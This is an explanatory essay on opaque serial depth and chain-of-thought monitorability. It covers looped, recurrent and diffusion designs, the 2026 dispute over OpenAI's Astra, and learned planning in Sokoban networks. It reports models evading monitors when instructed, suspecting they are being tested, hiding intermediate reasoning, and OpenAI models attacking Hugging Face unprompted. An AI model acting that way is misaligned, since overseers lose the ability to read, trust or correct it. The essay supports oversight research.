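In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and take 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and take 151 + 2 log₂ *T* steps each, where *T* is the number of tokens. For *T* = 32,768, that is 181 steps each, so the layers take 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 = 4,442 steps in total. Reading the input and producing the output take another 48. Doubling the length of the text would add only eight steps.

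These numbers depend on what counts as a step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, by Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at Redwood (2026), allows a single gate to compute any function of two 32-bit values and gives a figure of 1,954 for the same Gemma model. A figure for one model is therefore useful mainly for comparison with figures calculated the same way for other models.

Different kinds of design differ by much more than this. In the next table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the width of the vectors and *K* the number of reasoning steps before the answer. The table omits constant factors.

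| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
| Chain of thought in unreadable vectors | *K* *L* (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between queries | no limit in terms of *L*, *T* and *D* |

The last row has no limit because a model could read a stored vector, work on it, store the result and repeat this in every later session. If people can read the memory, it doesn't add to the depth.

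The figure for recurrent networks is too high for some of them. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Mamba and DeltaNet, two common recurrent layers, have an equivalent parallel form. In the DeltaNet layer that tracked the ball under the cups, each update multiplies the state by a matrix. A circuit can multiply the matrices in pairs, much as a transformer can merge swaps, so 10,000 updates take 14 rounds of matrix multiplication instead of 10,000 sequential steps. Such a network is only moderately deeper than a transformer, even if the software runs it one token at a time. A looped transformer's depth normally grows with the number of loops, but the Huginn paper also describes a version whose loops share cache entries. In that version, late loops on one token can feed early loops on the next, so the depth grows with the length of the text.

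### What an upper bound leaves open

Opaque serial depth is defined for the function that a trained network computes, so it depends on the weights. If every weight were zero, the shortest circuit would be trivial. But the bound is calculated from the code alone and has to hold for every setting of the weights. A low bound is therefore strong evidence, because no training can produce a hidden chain longer than the bound. A high bound shows only that the design does not prevent a long chain. Huginn's design permits a chain through all its loops, yet Wang and Reid found that on short prompts it kept its own earlier results for only about two rounds.

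A high bound can also come from operations that have nothing to do with reasoning. Mixture-of-experts models have many alternative MLPs in each layer and send each token through only a few. Engels and colleagues ran DeepMind's automatic calculator on one such model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, and got a bound of 21,235, compared with 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has no experts. The calculator had counted a sorting step that groups tokens by expert and is later undone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had earlier calculated 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model and concluded that experts probably lower the depth. This is weak evidence about experts, because their example had 28 layers and a text of 512 tokens, while the model they compared it with had 48 layers and a far longer text.

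Sheffield and colleagues report a similar problem with their own measure. In each of its 61 layers, the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice runs a 100-step operation that repeatedly normalises a table of 16 numbers. These operations account for 12,200 steps, the largest single contribution to the calculated depth, though they have no learned weights and could hardly be used for hidden planning. Without them, the longest remaining path would be 25% shorter. The researchers regard this result as a flaw in their definition.

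No one knows how many of these elementary steps make up one step of a plan, either. Sheffield and colleagues find that the depth of open models grows roughly with the fourth root of the number of active weights. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. Engels and colleagues note that recent models have become better at answering, without writing anything down, questions that require two or three linked facts. Models can evidently learn to do more with a given number of steps, and a calculation from the design would not reflect this improvement.

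### Reasoning in vectors

Engineers have a reason to let a model reason without writing tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 100,352 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the vector used to choose it may contain more than a thousand numbers. In continuous latent chain of thought, the model feeds that final vector straight back into its first layer and samples no token until it is ready to answer. The standard example is Coconut, which Meta introduced in 2024. With a thousand such steps, the opaque serial depth is a thousand times that of one forward pass, unless the vectors turn out to be readable.

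Reasoning that a model does in vectors may sometimes be interpretable. *MUX* (2026) trains a model to pack several words into each vector. It reports that probes could recover interpretable reasoning from the vectors and that the vectors contributed to the answer.

The full-bandwidth transformer keeps the written tokens and adds a second channel beside them. At each step, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the sampled token's vector *e* with the previous final vector *h*:

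next input = (*W h*) ⊙ σ(*G e*)

Here *W* and *G* are learned tables of weights, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The hidden vector supplies the content, and the written token scales each part of it.

Wang and colleagues trained versions with a billion weights. After instruction tuning, a version trained on 400 billion tokens solved 71.0% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems. An ordinary transformer solved 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. On the same data, the new version needed 28% more training computation. Before instruction tuning, it also tended to write shorter reasoning, as one would expect if it did part of its reasoning in the vector. The effect was weaker after training on reasoning that ordinary models had written.

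The extra channel allows longer chains of hidden computation, although, as Wang and colleagues note, it adds no total serial depth beyond constant factors, since *T* tokens still take *T* passes through *L* layers. In an ordinary transformer, a readable token interrupts the chain after every pass, while here a vector is passed along with the token. For an answer of 420 tokens from their 24-layer model, the longest hidden chain grows from 24 layers to 24 × 420 = 10,080. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the chain of thought harder to monitor and suggest building monitors that read the hidden vectors.

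One of the researchers' own experiments suggests that the trained model uses very little of this chain. To rebuild the KV cache from stored text without rerunning the model token by token, they processed all the tokens in parallel, fed the resulting vectors back in one position later, and repeated this. On four solutions to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, three passes reproduced the cache with an error of about 1.2% and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. Three passes cannot reproduce the effects of a hidden chain longer than three passes, so the model can have made little use of one. But the sample was small, and the researchers had never trained the model with more than three passes. Training that rewarded correct answers to long problems might teach it to use a longer chain.

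### Who decides what is readable

Calculating opaque serial depth requires deciding which nodes people can read, and this decision can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation. If further training turned a thousand-token chain of thought into a code people can't read, the bound for Gemma 3 1B would rise from 4,490 to as much as 4.5 million, even though its layers and connections had not changed.

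Brown-Cohen and colleagues offer two ways to decide. One is to test whether people, or a model used in their place, can answer questions about the computation from what the node contains. For example, an experimenter adds a hint to some prompts, and a monitor has to tell from the chain of thought which prompts had it. The other is to look at what training rewarded. Text that a model learned to write by imitating people should mean roughly what it appears to mean. Reinforcement learning weakens this argument, because it rewards whatever text leads to correct answers. Researchers can check whether the text's meaning has drifted by replacing the model's reasoning with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something that the paraphrase removed, although unfamiliar wording alone can also lower its score.

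An observer can read a model's intermediate states and still not be able to follow its reasoning. If one state contains "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", the observer knows that the model changed its answer but not why. A written chain of thought usually includes the reasons, because models learned from people who explained their steps.

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a rule that developers could apply before training, when they can still choose another design. A node counts as a readable break in the chain under their rule if it meets three conditions:

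- The model learned from human-understandable material, such as text or code, to produce its outputs at this point.
- It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training.
- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

The resulting measure is called NLS depth, for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth. The third condition closes a loophole in which a developer could translate the model's activations into long passages of text after each step and back before the next. Every step would then pass through words, but the words would only encode the activations.

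Ordinary training after the initial stage does not affect NLS depth. Chain-of-thought tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning has made them illegible. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring legible text, but developers would then have an incentive to train the reasoning to look like clear English, which might make it less honest. They also considered measuring what a model can do without writing anything, which is closer to what overseers care about. But nobody can know the result before training, and it depends on how hard the testers try to bring out the ability. They recommend measuring this ability separately.

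The two groups agree about most current models but not about every design.

| What passes between steps | Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary written chain of thought | readable | readable |
| Chain of thought after very heavy reinforcement learning | may stop being readable | readable |
| Blocks of text that the model revises as a whole | readable | readable |
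| Averages of the vectors for several tokens | readable | unreadable |
| Final vectors, as in Coconut | depends on how they were trained | unreadable |

Some errors are acceptable in a rule that helps people decide which model to build, because the rule gives an answer before the model exists. They are harder to justify once a model has been built, because researchers can examine what its intermediate states contain.

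### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind made DiffusionGemma by fine-tuning Gemma 4 26B A4B, the mixture-of-experts model mentioned above. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), DiffusionGemma usually needs only about 12 of the 48 permitted rounds to refine a block of 256 tokens. After each round, the system keeps the tokens the model is confident about and replaces the others with random ones.

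Each round also passes on a vector for every position in the block. This vector is an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model has just assigned to them. If the model gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, the next round receives 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog". The model can thus keep several options open without showing them in the visible tokens.

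Engels and colleagues calculated the opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read what passes between rounds.

| Model | Opaque serial depth, at most | Relative to Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, states between rounds opaque | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 rounds. It would be about a third as high with the 12 to 16 rounds the model used in practice.

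To find out which assumption was right, Engels and colleagues restricted the vectors. In one version they kept only the *k* most likely tokens at each position, and in another only tokens with a probability above a threshold *p*. They spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased any information it might have contained. With *k* = 8 or *p* = 0.03, the model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so it did not need the erased information for these tasks.

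Even a few surviving tokens could encode hidden reasoning, so Engels and colleagues ran the model on 800 prompts from real chatbot conversations and compared those tokens with the finished text. They counted a token as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at its own position or at one up to ten places away. With the 0.03 threshold, more than 85% of the tokens were explained even in the first rounds, so they were mostly guesses at the final text. The results for the eight most likely tokens were less clear, because late in the process the model often gives one token most of the probability and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Those seven are probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that they carried hidden reasoning.

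The restriction experiment shows that the model can perform well with a few tokens, and the comparison with the finished text shows that most of those tokens have an ordinary meaning. Neither experiment rules out that the unrestricted model also uses the rest. The performance figures are averages over many problems, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the restriction fails on particular ones. They call the case for the lower figure "not airtight".

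They also tested monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what it is doing and why. Monitors that read the full responses did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. But most of those responses spanned many blocks, and DiffusionGemma writes its blocks one after another, like an ordinary model. Its reasoning within a single block may be harder to follow.

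Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma for a sequence in which each number depends on earlier ones, and told it to write "Gold" wherever a number ended in the digit 3. In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to compute later numbers in the same block, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the final text omitted a digit that the calculation depended on. A monitor with access to the intermediate rounds would have seen the digit, but would have had to read much more.

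### A design figure that depends on training

Anyone with the code could have calculated the figure of 608,016 before DiffusionGemma existed. The figure of 23,571 also comes from the code, but it describes the model only if people can read the states between rounds, and the evidence that they can came from experiments on one set of trained weights. Another model with the same design could fail the same tests. The claim that DiffusionGemma reasons roughly as openly as its sister model is therefore mechanism-based, even though it is expressed in terms of circuit depth.

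The design makes a favourable result more likely, because each vector is an average of token vectors and so tends to point towards words. But the training gives some reason for doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect the intermediate states of diffusion models to be readable because such models usually learn to restore text in a single round, with no reward for passing useful hidden information to the next. The technical report describes a second stage of training for DiffusionGemma, in which reinforcement learning rewarded good results while the developers cut the number of rounds. Such training could in principle teach a model to pass hidden information between rounds. Engels and colleagues warn that a large amount of it could make a future model's states much more opaque.

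Sheffield and colleagues' rule gives DiffusionGemma a high NLS depth regardless of what these experiments found, because averages of token vectors were not part of its original training on text. They consider the experiments worthwhile but expect such methods to work less well on larger models. This is a reasonable prediction about future systems, though nobody has yet tested it on a larger diffusion model. The high figure is probably misleading as a description of the released DiffusionGemma.

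As a harder test, Engels and colleagues propose training a version of DiffusionGemma to reason strategically between rounds while keeping that reasoning out of its final answer. If the restricted vectors and the token comparison exposed the hidden reasoning, researchers would have much more reason to trust these methods when they find nothing.

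## The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's Astra

In September 2026, a dispute broke out over the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders had no access to the model's code or weights, unlike Engels and colleagues, who had both for DiffusionGemma. They had to judge Astra by a label, then by a single figure, and finally by OpenAI's own test results.

### The report and the reply

On September 1, The Information, in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, or looping, which passes each token through the same layers several times. The report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development", according to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

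The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". *Red Alert* (Marcus, 2026) warned that such techniques might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company might be crossing one of the industry's few "redlines". The subject was already sensitive because OpenAI models had attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford told Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to find out what had happened.

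Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that monitoring chains of thought could become harder, but "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) points out that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to evaluate and report how well overseers can monitor their models. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, one of the people now criticising OpenAI, was also a co-author.

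| Statement about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; Pachocki did not deny it |
| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible | Kahn's paraphrase of Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers |
| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| It runs a particular number of loops | Outsiders' guesses |
| It is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor | OpenAI's published tests |

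If Kahn's paraphrase is accurate, OpenAI researchers have in effect confirmed that Astra loops. But Pachocki doesn't mention loops in the words Kahn quotes, and in December researchers were still writing that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### Thirty-two layers twice or sixty-four layers once

A model that loops can still write down its reasoning. Kahn writes that the final answer is the only natural-language output of a looped transformer, but OpenAI has published extracts from Astra's chains of thought and uses a monitor that reads them. Looping can change how much the model computes between written tokens.

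Compare a network that runs 32 layers twice with one that runs 64 different layers once. Each token passes through 64 layers in both. If each layer takes 181 elementary steps, like the layers in Gemma 3 1B that attend to the whole text, the layers contribute at most 64 × 181 = 11,584 steps to the opaque serial depth of either network. (This assumes that the loops do not share cache entries.)

The 64-layer network can also compute everything that the looped one can, because its designers could make layers 33 to 64 exact copies of layers 1 to 32. The looped network cannot compute everything that the 64-layer one can, because it has to use the same weights on its second pass. So an ordinary network of equal depth can do any hidden reasoning that a looped one can. A loop could still make some kinds of reasoning easier to learn, as the small advantage of looped models on simple reasoning tasks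 suggests, but showing this requires evidence from trained models.

Some people nevertheless worry more about the looped network, because its developer can increase the number of loops without adding any weights. Twenty loops instead of two would mean 640 layer applications and up to 115,840 steps. An ordinary network of that depth would need 640 separate layers, and its developer would have to run all of them throughout training. The developer of a looped model could do most of the training with a few loops and add more towards the end, or even after training, as is possible with Huginn.

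This argument concerns what OpenAI could do later, so a low depth today doesn't refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that extra loops would be useful. In Huginn and Ouro, the later loops often contributed little, and Loopie runs each layer only twice. A developer who raised the loop count might get a slower model that reasons no better. The best evidence would come from testing Astra with different numbers of loops, but outsiders cannot do this.

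Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the example it set. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other companies might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. This concern is a prediction about competitors, so measurements of Astra could not refute it. Looped models with downloadable weights had already appeared in July, but the use of the technique in a leading commercial model would give other companies a stronger reason to copy it.

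### What a factor of two leaves out

Pachocki's figure is more informative than the label because it concerns the quantity that matters for the argument from design. Hashim infers from the figure that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. GPT-4, released in 2023, could not do much in one step.

Even the top of Pachocki's range would not be unusual. Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of open models to grow 22% a year, which would double it in about three and a half years, roughly the time between GPT-4 and Astra. At that rate, a developer might have reached the same depth by adding layers instead of looping.

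But the figure is hard to interpret. Pachocki gave a ratio without saying whether it counts layers or elementary steps, and OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's number of layers when it released that model. Because the baseline is GPT-4, the ratio also does not show whether Astra is deeper than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI compares it with in most of its safety tests.

A more serious problem is that depth limits the number of steps in a hidden computation but not how much a model achieves with each step. GPT-4 is a good guide to what Astra can do without writing out its reasoning only if the two models use their layers about equally well. OpenAI published evidence against this assumption two days after The Information's report.

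### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced the tests the previous December. In each test, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether this influenced the answer.
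- In a process test, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something that the researchers can check in the output, such as whether a program cheats.

The score, which they call g-mean², combines two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases that the monitor flags) × (share of other cases that it clears)

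A monitor that flags 80% of the true cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the others. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for computing the score.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes the results of OpenAI running these tests on Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor.

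| What the monitor could read | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap at greater lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | higher |
| Chain of thought, actions and outputs | lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row came from shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. In three test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, but it persisted in two others. In one of these, on health questions, an added piece of information shifted Astra's answers, but the justification in its written reasoning seemed independent of that information.

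The improvement in the second row is partly real, since Astra's final answers mentioned the added information more often in two environments. Other gains came from the monitor's mistakes about GPT-5.6 Sol or from quirks of the tests.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request. Low controllability is better for oversight, because a model that can control its written reasoning may be able to make it misleading. Each test gives the model an ordinary exam question and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write it entirely in lowercase letters. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compared chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. As recently as March 2026, OpenAI had found models' reasoning generally easy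 to monitor.

These results do not show that Astra misbehaves more. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. However, Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected it was being tested on 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found a similar improvement after excluding tasks where either model showed such signs. This correction can only exclude tasks where the models wrote down their suspicions, so it becomes less reliable as their reasoning becomes less informative.

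### Performance without a chain of thought

The most direct way to find out how much a model can do without visible reasoning is to stop it from writing any and see which tasks it can still perform. Some of the tasks must require an immediate answer, such as a single number, because otherwise the model could reason in its answer or in the commands it sends to other software.

OpenAI found that Astra could do far more tasks in this condition than earlier models. The system card also cites evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which suggest that the time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

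A depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's is compatible with this jump, so anyone who took Pachocki's figure to mean that little had changed would have been wrong. People alarmed by the label correctly expected Astra to be harder to monitor, but they had no evidence of how much harder. They would have made the same forecast for a model with the same label that barely uses its loops.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it succeeded more often than its predecessor, but apparently only on tasks it could do without written reasoning. One would expect this limit from Korbak and colleagues' argument from design, and OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needs in unrelated text. But fewer tasks now require the model to write out its reasoning.

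The trend extends beyond one model. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The institute thinks other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace reading the chain of thought.

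### Does the decline depend on architecture?

Pachocki said that monitorability is declining for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes." This could mean that it would have declined even with the same architecture, or that the new architecture contributed nothing to the decline. The evidence is much better for the first claim, which is weaker.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), an essay published three days after Astra's release, gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, which makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning itself. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, improvements in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, make models more capable without any written reasoning.

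All three could affect a model whose layers and connections never change. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence for the second. Training can also make a model easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. The method improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to obscure its reasoning from a monitor.

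OpenAI goes further in the system card, saying it is "quite confident" that the changes in controllability are "not differentially due to any architectural changes". It describes no comparison between designs to support this. The rise during reinforcement learning shows that training matters, but OpenAI notes that earlier models did not follow this pattern. Something about Astra is therefore different, and it may be the architecture.

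The case for excluding architecture is weaker still for performance without a chain of thought. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which Pachocki co-wrote, identified two things that improve it: lower perplexity and "some architectural changes". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

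Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token that actually came next. If it gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8. The study links reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models to higher controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

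The effects of pretraining and architecture are also hard to separate. Developers often adopt a new architecture because it predicts text better with the same amount of compute, so some of the improvement that Pachocki credits to pretraining may come from the architecture.

One way to look for an additional effect is to check whether Astra does better without a chain of thought than its perplexity predicts. draganover's LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) presents evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a chain of thought, and argues that architecture can add to this ability. Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that OpenAI included Astra when it fitted its trend line, which made Astra look ordinary. According to the summary,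 when the line was fitted only to earlier models, Astra was about 6.6 standard deviations above it on one benchmark, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was about 8 above it on another.

If those secondhand figures are right, perplexity alone does not explain Astra's silent performance. Looping may not explain the rest, because Astra probably also differs from earlier models in its data and later training. The shorter chains of thought could result from more hidden computation, as in the full-bandwidth transformer, or from better weights in a model with the same design.

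OpenAI could distinguish between these explanations by training two smaller models on the same data to the same perplexity, one looped and one not, and testing both without a chain of thought. If Astra loops, the company could also vary the number of loops in the finished model, although a model may do badly with fewer loops simply because it wasn't trained to run with fewer. The monitorability scores apply only to the version and settings OpenAI tested, so a later Astra with more loops would need new tests even if its weights were the same.

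## Planning: a search routine or a learned habit of looking ahead

People worry about unseen reasoning partly because a model might use it to plan. If a model planned several steps ahead without writing them down, it could pursue an aim that its overseers never read about. Researchers need a definition of planning to find out whether a system does this, and they have used several.

Planning here means working out, at the time of the choice, what would follow from an action and from its alternatives, and choosing by comparing the results. In Sokoban, the puzzle game used in many of the experiments below, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. A player who plans works out where each push would lead and picks one after which every box can still reach a target.

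A player can make the same push without planning, by having memorised what to do in that position. A player may also know the next ten moves without having weighed any others, as a commuter knows every turn of the drive home. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from the model's activations, but counting in twos takes no planning. A model can also write out a plan because its training text is full of plans, and then do something else. If it uses the written steps to compare its options, it is planning, but in text that an overseer can read.

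Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, object to definitions of planning that depend on a system's inner workings. They ask whether we should deny that a network plans if it has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They prefer to test whether a system copes with a huge variety of new situations, learns from little data, and does better with more time to think. These tests suit someone who only wants to predict scores, but an overseer who wants to catch a plan while it is forming has to know whether there is one inside the network.

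### Tree search in AlphaZero and MuZero

AlphaZero plans by design, with the kind of search described earlier for the full Leela engine. At each point in its tree of possible continuations, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* *P*(*a*) √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the average forecast for the positions the search has reached through move *a*, *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gives that move, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to it, and *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant *c* is about 1.25 in MuZero, a successor that reuses most of this search.

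Suppose the search has visited move A eight times and move B once. A's average forecast is 0.5 and its probability is 0.7, while B's are 0.4 and 0.3. Then A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.7 × 3/9 ≈ 0.79, and B scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.3 × 3/2 ≈ 0.96. The search tries B next because it has hardly examined B, even though A looks better so far.

AlphaZero uses the real rules of the game to work out the position after each move. MuZero, which DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), has to learn a substitute for the rules. It consists of three learned functions:

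*z*₀ = *h*(current position)

(*z*ₖ₊₁, reward) = *g*(*z*ₖ, action)

(move probabilities, forecast) = *f*(*z*ₖ)

The search runs entirely on the vectors *z*. Training optimizes the model to predict rewards, forecasts and move probabilities accurately, but does not require *z* to resemble a board. The aim is for planning with the learned model to give the same results as planning in the real game.

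The claim that MuZero compares predicted consequences is based on its architecture and is true for any setting of the weights, but the quality of the predictions depends on training. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents on three simple games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. The learned model predicted the rewards of the agent's usual behaviour almost perfectly over a few steps and less well over longer stretches. Its predictions were also worse for sequences of actions that the agent was less likely to take.

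This is a serious weakness in a planner, which is most useful when it finds something better than the usual move. To isolate the model's contribution, He, Moerland and colleagues removed the move probabilities that guide the search and replaced the forecasts with random play inside the model. This unguided search worked somewhat for the cart and pole, though much less well than with the true rules, and failed completely in the other two games. With its usual guidance, MuZero still did better than its policy network alone. The move probabilities apparently save time and keep the search near familiar moves, where the model is more accurate. The three games are far simpler than Go, so the problem may be larger or smaller in MuZero's better-known applications.

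### Sokoban without a built-in planner

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan if nobody gave it a model of the game or a search routine. Their network, the DRC, has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Each layer keeps a grid of numbers that matches the squares of the warehouse. Training used only rewards, such as points for getting a box onto a target. The table compares the DRC with other networks after a billion training steps, on levels none of them had seen.

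| Network | Planning structure in the design | Levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC | none | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | none | 96% |
| Ordinary convolutional network | none | 92% |
| I2A | simulates possible futures | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid | none | 74% |
| ATreeC | layers arranged as a search tree | 57% |
| Value iteration network | computes the value of squares step by step | 56% |

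The three networks with a planning structure all did worse than the feedforward networks without one, so resembling a planner is a poor guide to performance. Recurrence alone did not ensure good performance either. The DRC also benefited from extra time to compute, solving about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels when the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start.

A large collection of rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a DRC's activations in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They trained linear probes on the activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predicted directions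 usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

So far, the network could just be predicting its own habits. To test this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal and tried to make the agent take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. Each figure below is the share of 200 levels that the agent solved by the long route.

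| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Route of a box | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The agent evidently acts on these representations. They also became more accurate while the agent stood still, and they emerged in training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra steps. The evidence that the network *evaluates* its plans is weaker, consisting of examples in which the decoded route first runs into an obstacle and then changes to a longer one that works.

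In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) distinguish planning from search. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and selecting the best. In their DRC, which has 1.29 million weights, a probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Changing the activations redirected a box as intended in 49% of cases on hard levels, or 82% if any alternative direction counted. But they found no representation of how good each plan was and no sign of several complete plans held at once, so they conclude, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

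A year later, some of the same researchers partly worked out the algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They found that 59 of the network's 96 grids of numbers store routes. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" grid means that a box or the agent will move right from there. Erasing what these grids had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

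The weights show how the routes develop. The network starts short pieces of route at the boxes and the targets, and on each round it extends them by a square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a route runs into a wall or other obstacle, a negative number from the obstacle spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps, so another route can take over. Where two pieces conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Knowing this, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on levels of 10 × 10 squares, solved a 40 × 40 level. They found similar mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

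This network almost certainly computes consequences, since its weights encode where each push would take a box. It compares them only in a loose sense, because the routes compete without being scored. It is still the best evidence so far that training can produce planning in a network with no built-in planner.

### One line of play or several

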